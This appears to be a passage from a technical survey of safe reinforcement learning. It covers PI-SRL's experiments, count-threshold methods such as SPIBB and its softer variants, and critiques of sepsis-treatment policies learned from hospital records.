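Updates can make the ledge robot's record unsafe. The case (6, 3) has a value of −2, because two moves remain. Suppose noise lengthens the 3 m move to 4.1 m. The robot stops 1.9 m from the edge and the task ends, so δ = −1 + 0 − (−2) = 1 and the program replaces the case with (6, 4.1). If noise later lengthens the move to 5.2 m, the robot still stops safely, δ is again positive and the case becomes (6, 5.2). Both longer moves were safe from 6 m, but the robot also copies this case from any other distance at which 6 m is the nearest recorded state, such as 4.6 m. From there, a 5.2 m move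 takes it over the edge, whereas the original 3 m move would not have.

The updates are also one-sided, since a good result raises the value of a recorded state and replaces its action, while a bad result changes neither. García and Fernández acknowledge that learning this way is risk-seeking. They chose it partly to keep bad experience from degrading the record, and the test on the episode's total reward helps with that. In a noisy environment, however, a lucky result can still replace a recorded action with a worse one.

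### Car parking

In the simplest test, the agent steers a simulated car past an obstacle and into a garage at a constant speed of 1 m/s. The state is the car's position and angle. The agent gets up to 10 points for parking, depending on how well the car is centred. It loses 1 point for a collision and 0.1 for every other step. Steering commands range from −1 to 1, and García and Fernández add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both the steering and the reward. This noise is part of the environment and is separate from σ. The baseline policy takes the long way round the obstacle and averages 4.75 points per trial.

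With σ = 0, the car never collided and never improved on the copy. With σ = 9×10⁻⁴, it still never collided and did only slightly better. It did best with σ = 9×10⁻², scoring a total of 3,053 points over 500 trials, averaged over ten runs. That is about 6.1 points per trial, or 29% more than the baseline policy. But it also collided a mean of 78.8 times per run, or about once every six trials. Raising σ to 9×10⁻¹ produced many more collisions and a lower reward.

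The improvement came from a change of route. In one run with σ = 9×10⁻², after 50 trials the car had found a shorter path on the same side of the obstacle, though this path passed closer to it. After 100 trials, the record also contained an even shorter path on the other side. After 200 trials, the cases for the old route were no longer in the record. The controller still copied its nearest case, but the car now followed a route that the baseline policy had never taken.

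García and Fernández take this task as evidence that PI-SRL can handle values that change sharply near an obstacle. They also acknowledge that it cannot avoid all failures when the known region borders the failure states, because exploratory noise will often push the agent into them. In this task the better routes lie close to the obstacle, so the known region moves towards the failure states as the agent improves.

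García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with two other methods. One, by Martín and de Lope, evolves neural networks from a starting population that includes copies of safe policies. It had won the helicopter event of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. In car parking, it reached a final reward similar to PI-SRL's, but more slowly and with more collisions. The other, by Geibel and Wysotzki, estimates the probability ρ of ending in failure and maximises ξV − ρ, where ξ sets how much reward counts relative to risk. With ξ set to favour reward, the car crashed consistently.

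### Familiar commands with noisier steering

García and Fernández then raised the standard deviation of the steering noise from 0.1 to 0.3 and set σ to 0, but kept the record that PI-SRL had built under the lower noise. Every command came either from that record or from the baseline policy, which is the strictest form of the restriction. Under the original noise, the car had used the same record without colliding, even with a little exploration. Under the higher noise, it hit the wall repeatedly, and at still higher levels it collided in every episode.

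The state contained only position and angle, so, as with the wet floor in the ledge example, it left out the change that could now make a command for a gentle turn produce a sharp one. The controller treats the situation as known until the car's state is more than θ from every recorded state, and by then the baseline policy may have no room left to correct the error.

Given this result, García and Fernández's statement that PI-SRL is completely safe if a designer runs only its first step holds, at most, for the conditions in which the program built the record. The test does not show how much the record contributed to the collisions, because García and Fernández do not report how the baseline policy performed alone under the higher noise. If the baseline policy would have collided too, handing control to it sooner would have helped little.

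The rewards rose slightly despite the collisions. The extra noise pushed the car into unknown states, where the baseline policy took over, and the program added some of those states to the record when an episode went well. But with σ = 0, the program could only replace a stored action with the same action. García and Fernández conclude that noise in the environment cannot replace deliberate exploration. The finding also matters for safety because it means that setting σ to 0 does not stop the agent from entering new states.

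### Helicopter hovering

The helicopter task is much larger. The agent receives 12 readings, sets four controls, and has to hover near a target for 6,000 steps in varying wind. An episode ends in a crash if the helicopter drifts more than 20 m from the target, tilts more than 30 degrees from the target orientation, or exceeds limits on its speed or rotation. Every reward is negative, so a total closer to zero is better. The table gives average totals over 5,000 episodes.

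| Method | Total reward, in millions | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| PI-SRL, σ = 0 | below −180.1 | none |
| PI-SRL, σ = 9×10⁻⁵ | below −180.1 | none |
| PI-SRL, σ = 9×10⁻⁴ | −180.1 | none |
| PI-SRL, σ = 9×10⁻³ | −75.7 | few |
| PI-SRL, σ = 9×10⁻² | no better than −75.7 | more than at 9×10⁻³ |
| Evolutionary method | −71.3 | significantly more than PI-SRL at 9×10⁻³ |
| Risk-sensitive method, all settings | worse than PI-SRL at 9×10⁻³ | more than PI-SRL at 9×10⁻³ |

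With σ = 9×10⁻⁴, PI-SRL raised the average score per episode from the baseline policy's −78,036 to about −36,000, removing more than half of the penalty without a crash. García and Fernández describe performance at the low and medium settings as weak, but this result is better evidence for safe improvement than the higher scores at σ = 9×10⁻³, which involved crashes.

The evolutionary method scored slightly higher than PI-SRL, and all of its crashes came early in learning, while PI-SRL's came later. This difference hardly matters in a simulation, but anyone training a real helicopter would need to avoid every crash, early or late. The risk-sensitive method began to avoid danger only after about 3,000 episodes, once it had crashed often enough to estimate the probability of a crash. PI-SRL's risk function needs no crashes because it measures only the distance to recorded states.

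García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran PI-SRL on this task again with σ = 9×10⁻³. On average, 5,333 of the 6,000 states in an episode were known, and the baseline policy still chose the action in the other 667, about one in nine. They also skipped the cloning step and began with an empty record. Rewards started lower but caught up, and the number of failures was similar. A designer who only wants a better policy can therefore leave cloning out.

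The 2019 paper also criticises the two-valued risk function. If a helicopter is already about to crash when it reaches an unknown state, the baseline policy takes over too late to save it. The paper's policy reuse method therefore makes the baseline policy more likely to act as the distance from the record grows.

### Pole balancing and business management

In the pole-balancing test, a cart moves to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. An attempt fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 m from the centre. As in the other tasks, more exploration brought more reward and more failures up to a point, here σ = 9×10⁻⁵, beyond which the reward fell. But in this task learning also made the controller safer. At that setting, it failed 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the next 8,000, so the failure rate per trial fell by more than half.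 The reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is central, so better policies keep the controller away from the states where it fails, whereas the car had to move closer to its obstacle to improve.

The business simulator shows that the method can be used for more than controlling machines. The agent runs a company against five hand-coded competitors, using 12 figures such as material costs to make 10 decisions such as the selling price. A game lasts 52 rounds unless the company goes bankrupt by losing more than 10% of its net assets. PI-SRL had no bankruptcies with σ at 0, 0.9 or 9. It earned the most at 90, with a few bankruptcies, but at 900 it earned less and went bankrupt more often. The risk-sensitive method had too few bankruptcies to learn its risk function.

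| Task | Readings | Action variables | θ | Maximum cases | σ with the highest PI-SRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 207 | 0.09 |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 12,572 | 0.00009 |
| Helicopter | 12 | 4 | 0.3 | 49,735 | 0.009 |
| Business simulator | 12 | 10 | 100 | 513 | 90 |

The best σ differs by a factor of a million between pole balancing and the business simulator. Part of the difference comes from the units of the actions, but a designer still cannot reuse one task's value for another. García and Fernández recommend starting at 9×10⁻⁷ and raising σ until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high. The designer may then discover that σ is too large only when something breaks. They warn in their 2019 paper that tuning by experiment can "cause failures while looking for parameters that avoid failures".

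### When the known region contains failures

PI-SRL's safety depends on García and Fernández's unproved assumption that no known state is a failure state. The algorithm does not check this assumption, which can be false even if no recorded state is a failure state, because every state within a distance θ of a recorded case counts as known. If a recorded state lies 2 m from a ledge and θ is 2.7 m, positions up to 0.7 m beyond the edge count as known.

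In another helicopter experiment, the assumption was plainly false. García and Fernández started the second step from records of three other policies, all with σ = 9×10⁻³.

| Starting record | Average reward per episode before learning | Crashes before learning | Result of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal policy | −13,940 | none | slight improvement |
| Poor policy | −91,724 | occasional | near-optimal, but with more crashes on the way than from a crash-free start |
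| Very poor policy | −108,548 | in nearly every episode | some improvement, then stuck well short of the best policies, with many crashes |

The 5% margin kept the near-optimal record from deteriorating. Only episodes that scored above −14,637 could change the record, and no episode with a crash scored that high. The poor record recovered because its occasional good flights supplied the updates. From both poor starts, crashes were most frequent early on and became rarer as the known region moved away from the failure states. When the 2019 paper repeated the test with poor policies as the baseline itself, PI-SRL again learnt well from the poor policy and badly from the very poor one.

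García and Fernández present these runs as a sign of robustness. That is true of the final policy, but the runs are less reassuring about safety during learning, because the method assigns a risk of 0 to a state near a recorded one even when the policy that supplied the record crashed from there. They suggest, as one possible addition, a mechanism to detect when a known state can lead directly to failure.

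### Later work

Few later papers build directly on this method. García and Shafie (2020), in *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, moved policy reuse out of simulation and applied it to a real NAO, a small humanoid robot. Starting from a safe but slow walk, the robot learnt much faster than with other leading algorithms and fell less often. However, a fall by a small robot does far less damage than a helicopter crash.

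Several systems from 2025 and 2026 retrieve past experience in similar ways, although they do not appear to descend from PI-SRL. The closest is CogRun, a system for robots that learn while working in unfamiliar terrain. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, pair a learner with a safe controller that does not learn. Designers set limits on readings such as speed, and the safe controller takes over whenever the robot exceeds them. The system stores what the safe controller does on those occasions. Later it retrieves the stored experiences that rank highest for similarity, frequency and recency, and averages their actions, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The learner's command is then

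(1 − η) × (the network's action) + η × (the averaged past action)

η is a blending weight, unrelated to the size limit in PI-SRL. It rises from 0 at the centre of the safe region to 1 near its boundary. With a single reading and limits equally far on either side of zero, η is the square of the reading's distance from zero as a fraction of the limit, so halfway to the limit the past actions have a weight of 0.25. García and Fernández had similarly suggested raising σ when the known region is far from failure and lowering it when the region is close.

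Cai and his co-authors tested CogRun on a four-legged robot in real forests and on an off-road vehicle in a simulated forest, and report significant gains in safety and performance. CogRun's fallback depends on stated physical limits, so a misleading record cannot keep the safe controller from taking over. But the designers have to know those limits beforehand, while PI-SRL needs only a safe policy to copy. Averaging past actions also carries a risk that copying a single case avoids. If one past action steered left around a tree and another steered right, their average may point straight at the tree.

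Like PI-SRL, *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) retrieves a single nearest case. For each state, its memory stores the action with the highest total reward so far. A language model enriches the state descriptions so that situations with the same function end up close together, which addresses the weakness of raw Euclidean distance. The memory replaces an entry only when a new result is better, so a lucky outcome can persist, as it can in PI-SRL.

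Other recent methods store failures instead of safe actions. In *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), the agent compares its current observation with a sample of past unsafe ones. If the average distance is below a threshold, it checks the proposed action before taking it. Otherwise it takes the action without checking. As with risk mapping, the agent therefore continues as normal in a state unlike any on record, whereas PI-SRL would hand control to the baseline policy. *Learning From Failures* (2026) retrieves failures from similar states and picks out those with the worst outcomes. It then scores several candidate actions by their distance from those past mistakes and by a learned estimate of risk.

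A soft restriction can use past experience only to adjust the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Control* (2025) presents a method that retrieves measurements of stored states and uses them to guide the policy towards safe and well-rewarded decisions. On six safety-critical control tasks, it earned higher rewards and broke fewer safety constraints than competing methods.

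## Requiring enough recorded uses before an action is allowed

In the ledge example and in PI-SRL, one past use was enough to permit an action. A stricter version counts how often each action was recorded in a given state, and the system can favour an action only when its count reaches a minimum.

### Why one past use is weak evidence

An action's Q-value is an average over everything that might follow it, and the record contains only a sample of those outcomes. Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard error of the estimate, which is roughly its typical distance from the true value, as

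σ / √N

N is the number of recorded uses, and σ is the standard deviation of the total reward across those uses. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many uses.

Suppose doctors have treated 100 patients in the same state. They gave 60 of them a low dose of a drug, 35 a medium dose and 5 a high dose. The average results, which serve as Q-estimates, are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If σ is 0.5 for every dose, the standard errors are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.22. The high dose's estimate is 0.2 above the medium dose's, which is less than the high dose's standard error.

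Always picking the highest estimate makes the problem worse, because it favours estimates that are too high by chance. If all three doses were really worth 0.5, the estimate for the high dose would exceed 0.72 about one time in six, compared with about once in 3,000 times for the low dose. Over hundreds of states, a learner that picks the highest estimate will often choose an action that few people have tried and that happened to go well.

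### Copying the baseline when the count is low

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, turn this observation into an algorithm called SPIBB. They designed it for cases where a bad policy could stay in use for a long time, such as software on many devices that engineers cannot quickly patch, or treatments whose results take years to appear. SPIBB learns from a fixed record and needs to know the baseline policy that produced it. It works as follows:

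1. Count how many times the record contains each action in each state.
2. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ uses as uncertain, where N∧ is the count threshold.
3. Build a model of the environment from the average rewards and transition frequencies in the record, and use it to compute Q-values.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action the same probability as the baseline policy does. Give all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest Q-value.
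5. Recompute the Q-values for the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

In the dosing example, the baseline policy gives the three doses with probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%. With a threshold of 20, only the high dose is uncertain, so its probability stays at 5%. The other 95% goes to the medium dose, which has a higher estimated value than the low dose. The estimated value per patient rises from 0.59 to 0.71.

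A threshold of 40 would make the medium dose uncertain too. The remaining 60% could then only go to the low dose, and the policy would be identical to the baseline. With a threshold of 5, no dose would be uncertain and every patient would receive the high dose, as they would under the basic rule from the ledge example.

SPIBB keeps rare actions as frequent as they were in the baseline instead of forbidding them, so it also preserves the baseline's rare mistakes. If the high dose had an estimate of 0.1, SPIBB would still give it to 5% of patients. Laroche and his co-authors therefore also tested a looser version that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. With that estimate, the looser version would stop using the high dose and give everyone the medium dose.

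SPIBB can also run without a model of the environment, by changing the Q-learning target to

r + γ [ Σ π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′) + p max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum covers the uncertain actions, and the maximum covers the others. The baseline takes action a′ with probability π_b(a′|s′), and p is the total probability it gives to the actions covered by the maximum. If the next state is the one in the dosing example, the bracket equals 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.71. The standard target would use 0.9, so a lucky average from five patients would also inflate the values of earlier states.

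Often nobody has written the baseline policy down. Hospital records, for instance, list treatments but not the rule doctors used to choose them. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds that apply when designers have to estimate the baseline from the record.

### What the guarantee is worth

Laroche and his co-authors prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strict version of SPIBB scores no more than ζ below the baseline policy, where

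ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √[ (2 / N∧) × ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) ] − G

V is the largest possible size of the total reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the improvement that the model predicts. Quadrupling the threshold halves the first term. A larger threshold also leaves fewer actions that the policy can favour, so G tends to shrink. Earlier guarantees of this kind required enough data for every state-action pair, whereas SPIBB requires it only for the pairs whose probabilities it can change.

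Even so, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. One of the paper's test environments has 25 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. With a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128. The theorem then guarantees only that the new policy will not score more than about 128 below the baseline, when the maximum total reward is 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 33 million uses of each state-action pair. At practical thresholds, the evidence for SPIBB's safety therefore comes from experiments.

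Recent papers describe the guarantee differently. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that guaranteeing safe improvement takes a substantial amount of data per pair, and presents SPIBB as a practical alternative. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) applies the count threshold to games with several players and states that falling back on the baseline guarantees that performance cannot drop below it. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which allows a loss of up to ζ, and a larger loss with probability δ.

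The guarantee also applies to average reward, which can hide rare disasters. If an action causes serious harm in one use out of 100, there is an 82% chance that 20 recorded uses will include no such case, in which case the action would pass a threshold of 20 with an excellent average.

### How SPIBB performed

Laroche and his co-authors repeated each of their small-scale tests 100,000 times, with a new random record each time. They report the average score across all runs and across the worst 1%. In one test, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite corner, and its moves go in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline policy scores 0.4 and the best possible policy scores 0.6.

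Ordinary learning from the record beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large records. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large record contained them only once or twice, and the learner mistook chance results for real advantages. SPIBB's worst runs matched or beat the baseline, except that the strict version did slightly worse when the threshold was low and the record held only ten trajectories. The looser version did better than the strict one, although it has no guarantee.

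A competing method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, matched SPIBB's average score but was hard to tune. It worked well with a penalty setting of 0.003. At 0.002 or less it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 or more the agent tended to stay in the middle of the grid, where the record had the most data, instead of moving toward the goal. Even at the best setting, its worst runs scored below the baseline when records were small.

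The benefit of SPIBB depends on the quality of the baseline. In randomly generated environments with 50 states, ordinary learning beat SPIBB in both average score and safety when the baseline was poor, because almost any change was an improvement. When the baseline was close to optimal, only SPIBB remained safe, though its worst runs still lost some performance. The source of the record also matters. When the record came from a policy that acted at random, both versions of SPIBB were sometimes unsafe with thresholds of 10 or less and records of 20 trajectories or fewer.

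When readings are continuous, exactly the same state almost never recurs, so counting uses in it is impossible. For a helicopter simulation, Laroche and his co-authors replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. Each recorded use of an action adds 1 − d to its count, where d is the Euclidean distance between the recorded state and the present one. Uses at a distance greater than 1 add nothing. In the ledge example, the 3 m move recorded at 6 m would count as half a use at 5.5 m. This combines the similarity and count thresholds, so many uses in fairly similar states can replace a few in almost identical ones.

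The helicopter had nine thrust settings, and the records held 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. Standard deep Q-learning produced policies much worse than the baseline, and its worst 10% of runs received the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved the average score at thresholds of 1 or more, and the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. It also improved on the baseline when the researchers increased the noise in the helicopter's movement. PI-SRL's car had collided repeatedly in a similar test, but its record came from less noisy conditions, whereas SPIBB learnt from data collected under the new noise.

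Laroche and his co-authors chose the helicopter task because Euclidean distance makes sense there. With camera images, a pseudo-count based on Euclidean distance would have the same problems as any other method that uses it.

### Softer limits

A sharp threshold treats 19 uses very differently from 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces it with a budget for change. The new policy π must satisfy

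Σ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

in every state, where e(s, a) is an estimate of the error in the Q-value. The symbol ε here stands for the budget, not for a distance between states. Changing the probability of a rarely used action uses up more of the budget. The paper reports that this version, Soft-SPIBB, improved both safety and average performance compared with SPIBB at a threshold of 10.

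However, a soft limit can still favour a rare action if its estimate is high enough. Suppose the error in the dosing example is 1/√N and the budget is 0.1. Moving probability from the low dose to the high dose uses more of the budget than moving the same amount to the medium dose, but the estimated gain is twice as large, so the high dose offers slightly more estimated gain per unit of budget. The best use of the budget is therefore to raise the high dose's probability from 5% to about 22%.

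Sarafian and his co-authors limit the ratio of new to old probabilities instead. Their argument begins with the *improvement penalty*, the loss that errors in the Q-values can cause when a policy changes. The variance that each action contributes to this penalty grows with

(π_b(a|s) − π(a|s))² / π_b(a|s)

Raising the high dose from 5% to 100% makes this term about 18. Raising the low dose from 60% to 100% makes it only 0.27. To keep the term small, their *reroute constraint* requires

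c_min × π_b(a|s) ≤ π(a|s) ≤ c_max × π_b(a|s)

To find the best policy within these limits, the program first gives every action its minimum probability. It then distributes the rest in order of estimated value, starting with the highest, and raises each action as far as its maximum. With the paper's example limits of 0.5 and 1.5, the minimum probabilities in the dosing example are 30% for the low dose, 17.5% for the medium dose and 2.5% for the high dose. The program raises the high dose to its maximum of 7.5% and the medium dose to its maximum of 52.5%, which leaves 40% for the low dose.

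The result depends only on the order of the estimates, so the high dose would receive the same 7.5% if its estimate were 9 instead of 0.9. Sarafian and his co-authors expect this to make the method less sensitive to errors. An action the baseline never takes stays at zero, whatever its estimate.

The table compares the policies in the dosing example. The last column assumes that the high dose is really worth 0.4 and that the other estimates are correct.

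| Rule | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose | Estimated value | Value if the high dose is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| Highest estimate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| SPIBB, threshold 20 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Soft-SPIBB, budget 0.1 | 43% | 35% | 22% | 0.659 | 0.548 |
| Reroute, limits 0.5 and 1.5 | 40% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 0.635 | 0.598 |

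SPIBB does best here because the two common doses have accurate estimates and it can act on the difference between them without limit. Reroute is more cautious about common actions and ignores the total amount of data. If the record covered a million patients, the high dose would have 50,000 uses and a very accurate estimate, but reroute would still limit its probability to 7.5% in a single step. With only ten patients, the low dose would have six uses, and reroute would allow its probability to rise from 60% to 90%.

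Sarafian and his co-authors tested the constraint on a choice between two gambles. When the better gamble had much more variable payoffs, reroute learnt faster at first than the four alternatives because it delayed committing to the worse one. When the better gamble had steadier payoffs, reroute was slightly slower. They also report an advantage over a standard deep learning method in initial tests on four Atari games.

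Designers can also reduce the need for data by using what they already know about the environment, as *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) does. For example, if a robot's wheels slip equally often on every part of a floor, observations from one part can improve the estimates for the others.

### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about when to give each and how much. Letting a program experiment on patients would be unethical, but hospitals have large records of past treatments and their outcomes.

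In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built a system that recommends doses. They trained it on patient records from a Boston teaching hospital, divided into four-hour steps. A clustering program sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, including none, which gave 25 possible actions. The system received a reward of +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

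Komorowski and his co-authors restricted the system to actions that doctors took frequently, and excluded transitions recorded fewer than five times. They describe this as a sensible way to increase safety when a bad policy could do harm. The system removes rare actions and recommends the remaining action with the highest Q-value. SPIBB would instead copy the doctors' probabilities for the rare actions.

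They then estimated how well the policy would have done for patients in a separate set of 128 intensive care units. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in these units received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the system's policy.

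Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used records from the same Boston hospital but compared patients directly instead of sorting them into clusters. A neural network compressed each patient's history into 128 numbers, and the system used Euclidean distance to find the 300 most similar states on record. It combined two policies:

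- The *kernel policy* looks at which of those 300 patients survived, and copies their treatments in the same proportions.
- The *deep policy* uses a neural network to estimate Q-values, but cannot choose a treatment that doctors gave in fewer than 1% of the 300 cases.

Another program sets the weight of each policy based on factors such as the patient's age, the severity of the illness and the distance to the similar cases.

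| | AI Clinician | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17,083 admissions for development, 79,073 for testing | 15,415 adults |
| State | One of 750 clusters | 128 numbers |
| Actions | 25 dose combinations | 25 dose combinations |
| Minimum use | 5 recorded transitions | 3 of the 300 nearest cases, for the deep policy |
| Reward | Survival | Fall in predicted risk of death |
| Estimated score of doctors | 56.9 | 3.76 |
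| Estimated score of learned policy | 84.5 | 5.03 or 5.72, depending on the evaluation |

The two systems' scores are not comparable because their rewards differ. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the choice of similarity measure had a large effect. The kernel policy scored 4.46 when the state included the patient's history, but only 3.73, slightly below the doctors, when the state described only current measurements.

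Both minimums are low. The AI Clinician's training data contained roughly 200,000 four-hour steps, an average of about 10 per combination of state and action. About 19% of the patients in the Boston data died within 90 days, so outcomes scored as +100 or −100 have a standard deviation of about 78. If each use were an independent sample, an average over five uses would have a standard error of about 35 points, which is more than the 28-point gap between the system and the doctors.

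The AI Clinician's method of computing Q-values pools some data between states, so its actual errors may be smaller. But other researchers who replicated the approach found signs of the same problem. They linked its recommendations of high vasopressor doses to small samples. They also found that the model predicted some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving large doses, which is clinically implausible.

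Peng and her co-authors' 1% rule limits which treatments the deep policy can choose but not how often it chooses them, so a treatment that doctors used in 1% of similar cases could become the standard one. The deep policy recommended the highest dose of both drugs 3.8 times as often as the doctors did. A reroute constraint with a limit of 1.5 would have prevented such an increase.

The rule also has no similarity threshold. It uses each patient's 300 nearest cases, however different they are from the patient. The researchers acknowledge that an unusual patient's neighbours may not be very similar. They let the system give more weight to the deep policy for such patients, whereas PI-SRL would switch to the baseline policy.

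### Hidden differences between patients

Doctors choose treatments partly in response to things the record may leave out, such as a patient's appearance or what happened before admission. If they give more vasopressors to patients who look worse, the record will link the drugs with deaths the drugs did not cause. Statisticians call this *confounding*. As with the wet floor in the ledge example, the state omits something that affects the outcome.

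Requiring more uses reduces random error, but the average of a thousand biased cases is still biased. SPIBB's fallback is meant to be safe, but it could still do harm because it copies how often doctors used a dose without copying their reasons. If doctors gave the high dose to the sickest 5% of patients because of a sign that nobody recorded, SPIBB would give it to a random 5%.

The kernel policy shows how this kind of bias can arise. It recommended no treatment about twice as often as doctors did. Peng and her co-authors suggest that the survivors it copies may have been healthier to begin with. Suppose 200 of the 300 nearest patients were mildly ill and received no drugs, and 190 of them survived. The other 100 were severely ill and received drugs, and 60 survived. Doctors treated a third of the 300, but only 24% of the survivors had been treated. Copying the survivors would therefore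 reduce treatment, even if the drugs had saved many of the severely ill. The researchers concede that they cannot rule out hidden factors, even with about 50 measurements per patient.

Long time steps can also put misleading precedents into the record. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover with vasopressors, all within one four-hour step. The summary of that step may then show normal blood pressure together with a dose of vasopressors, and a system trained on it could learn to give the drug to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agree in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that four hours is coarse, but describe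 it as an initial compromise with the available data.

### Judging a policy by patients it never treated

The AI Clinician's estimated score has its own problems. Nobody had followed its policy, so Komorowski and his co-authors estimated its value with *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. Each patient's weight is the product, over all time steps, of

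(probability of the actual dose under the new policy) / (probability of that dose under the doctors' policy)

For this calculation, the AI Clinician was assumed to follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and choose one of the other 24 actions otherwise. If those 24 are equally likely, a single disagreement between the doctor and the system makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would. The average patient had about 14 time steps. If doctors agreed with the system half the time, independently at each step, only about five of the 79,073 test admissions would match its recommendations at every step.

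In practice, agreement at one step is not independent of agreement at the next. Stable patients who need no drugs are easy to match, because both the doctors and the system are likely to choose no treatment at every step. Jeter and his co-authors argue that the evaluation therefore leaves out the hardest cases. A death may not count against a policy if the policy differed from what the doctor did. As evidence, they cite a result in the original paper, where a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors.

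Komorowski and his co-authors reply that the evaluation of the no-treatment policy counts only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician does not benefit in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. Their reply explains the no-treatment policy's high score, but it also confirms that the method can score a dangerous policy highly because of the patients whose treatment happens to match it. Recommending more vasopressors makes one form of this bias less likely but does not rule out others.

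The size of the estimated benefit is another reason for doubt. If we ignore the discount factor, a score of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, whereas 16.4% of patients in the test data died in hospital. For the estimate to be right, changing the doses of two common treatments would have had to prevent about half of those deaths.

A weaker criticism came from Jeter and his co-authors, who built their own version of the system and showed that it recommended no treatment for several hours for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure. But their version used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski and his co-authors object that it was a different model and that a single patient proves little. They add that the patient's doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the drug.

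Their reply also defends the system's safety by reporting that, in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, 5% of doctors or fewer had chosen it. Each state has about 260 time steps on average, so 5% is about 13 uses. The restriction excludes treatments that doctors almost never gave, but the system still often recommends a minority choice based on a few cases.

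They also report that their model's simulations predicted a death rate of 22.47%, against an actual rate of 22.5%. This match shows that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' policy, but it doesn't test what would happen under the system's policy, which relies on much rarer combinations of states and doses. Komorowski and his co-authors emphasise that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready to direct treatment.

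Peng and her co-authors used a different estimator and checked its weights. About 90% were above zero, so nearly all the data contributed to the estimate, but a few patients had weights large enough to affect the result heavily. When they resampled the test data, their combined policy sometimes scored below the alternatives.

### Tests with doctors and patients

According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, researchers later asked intensive care experts to define safety rules and compared how often doctors and the AI Clinician would have broken them. They then retrained the system with a penalty for each violation, which made it safer in the situations the rules covered. A count threshold cannot distinguish common good practice from common bad practice, so this approach uses expert knowledge to correct for bad practice in the records.

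*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* found that doctors in a simulated intensive care unit changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their initial prescriptions varied widely even when they had identical information. This variation helps a system that learns from records by providing data on many doses. It also means that a low minimum count will exclude few of those doses.

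Testing on real wards has been limited. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a passive evaluation of the system in working hospitals. A further study, *AI Clinician XP2*, was meant to run the system in real time in intensive care with 64 participants. Its registry entry, dated February 2023, lists its status as unknown. XP2 was observational, and with so few participants it could not have shown whether the system saves lives.

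Randomised trials have tested the AI Clinician's general advice to give less fluid and more vasopressor. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, the plan for one such trial, cites observational studies that had linked larger volumes of fluid and later vasopressors with worse outcomes. But a large Scandinavian trial of restricted fluids found no reduction in deaths at 90 days.

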